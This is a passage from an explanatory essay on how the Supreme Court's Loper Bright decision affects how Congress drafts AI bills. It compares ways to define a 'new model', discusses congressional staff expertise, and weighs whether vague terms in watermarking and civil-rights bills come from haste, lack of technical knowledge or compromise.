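Congress could instead let the agency change the number itself. An agency has specialists and can act between elections. But a later president can direct it to weaken or ignore a rule, and the officials who write its rules are unelected. A detailed statute is harder to undo, but its mistakes are also harder to fix.

In 2024 the Supreme Court changed this choice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which ended Chevron deference to agencies. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may consider the agency's view. The Court also recognized that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so the change matters most when a bill uses a vague term and does not name anyone to define it. The hypothetical Model Testing Act, which applies to new models, could handle the word "new" in several ways.

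| Wording | Who settled disputes before the ruling | Who settles them now |
|---|---|---|
| "A new model," with no definition | The Commerce Department, if its reading was reasonable | A judge, who chooses the best reading |
| "A new model, as the Secretary defines it by rule" | The department, within limits | Still the department, if it stays within the law and explains its reasons |
| "A model trained with more than 10^26 operations" | The text, in most cases | The text, in most cases |

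Suppose a developer updates a model every month and the department decides that each update counts as new. Under the first wording, the developer can now ask a judge to reject that reading even if it is reasonable. Different courts could reach different answers, and companies might not know for years when they must test. The second wording adds only one clause to the bill, but members have to agree to trust the department with the decision.

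Legislators have often used vague text to reach a compromise. Two parties that disagree on how much testing to require can write "appropriate testing" and leave the decision to the agency. After *Loper Bright*, they can still do this if the bill makes clear that the agency decides. Otherwise, what the bill requires will depend on how judges read it as well as on who is president.

When the Supreme Court heard *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan said that Congress "can hardly see a week into the future" on AI. Marci Harris, who runs the POPVOX Foundation, quoted the remark in The Hill's *A year after Loper Bright, Congress has failed to step up* (2025). Harris argued that the ruling requires clearer laws just as Congress weakens its own expertise. That week, House appropriators had proposed cutting GAO's budget in half and the Library of Congress's by 10 percent. Harris's foundation trains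 congressional staff, so it has an interest in the argument, but the mismatch she describes is real. Noveck similarly told a House subcommittee that the ruling moved work from agency specialists to overstretched congressional offices.

Lower courts cited the decision more than 400 times in its first six months, according to Harris, but that count doesn't measure how many rules it has ended. The decision's effect on AI is still mostly a prediction, because Congress has passed no general AI law for judges to interpret.

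Many sponsors put off the technical decisions. Of the 240 federal bills that Pham and colleagues collected, 122 fell at least partly into a group about task forces and commissions. These bills are unlikely to misdescribe the technology, because they mostly call for others to study it. Ten of the watermarking documents likewise direct agencies to develop standards. That is reasonable when the science is unsettled, but Congress still has to decide what to require once the experts report.

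### Haste, ignorance or compromise?

A vague clause in a bill can result from haste, a lack of technical knowledge, or a compromise between lawmakers who disagree, and the text alone rarely shows which. The kind of flaw gives a weak clue. Circular definitions suggest haste, because someone who reads the definitions together can find them. A precise requirement that no developer can meet, like the one in H.R. 3831, suggests a lack of knowledge. A vague phrase in the most disputed part of an otherwise exact bill suggests a compromise.

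The watermarking study offers some evidence that the bills' drafters lacked technical knowledge. It also examined six papers from agencies and the European Parliament, several of which discuss detection and its failures in far more detail than the bills do. A 2024 paper from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards laboratory, lists five ways to hide a watermark and the weaknesses of each. Government specialists understood the problem, but their knowledge rarely reached the bills. Some of it came too late, since that paper appeared a year after H.R. 3831. Fábrega and colleagues also point out that agency papers are meant to explain techniques, while bills have to state rules.

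Other evidence suggests that Congress's staff shortage is not the only cause of these drafting problems. The European Union worked on its AI Act for three years with far more specialist help than a House office has, yet the act requires marks in a "machine-readable" format without defining the term. Of the four documents that use the term, only H.R. 7766, a House bill, defines it, using a definition its sponsors took from existing federal law. Two organizations with experienced lawyers also did not catch the circular definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act.

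Some vagueness in bills is deliberate. The American Privacy Rights Act defines "clear and conspicuous" without referring to any of its other defined terms, which can be a sign of a vague definition. Pham and colleagues note that drafters sometimes leave such terms open so that later rules can define them. Sponsors may also introduce a bill mainly to draw attention to a problem, which leaves them little reason to spend limited time on details that a committee would rewrite.

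None of these researchers interviewed the aides who wrote the bills or compared offices with different levels of expertise. They also read the bills without seeing how they would work in practice. Several of the 24 specialists Carvão and colleagues interviewed warned that a law's effects depend on funding and enforcement as well as wording. Interviewees also cautioned that a bill's political progress is a poor guide to its quality.

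Researchers could learn more by comparing the first version of each bill with the version a committee approved, starting with the 11 AI bills that committees approved in the summer of 2026. If committee staff usually fix circular definitions and impossible demands, those flaws come mostly from a lack of time or knowledge in members' offices. Vague terms that remain after a markup are more likely to be deliberate.
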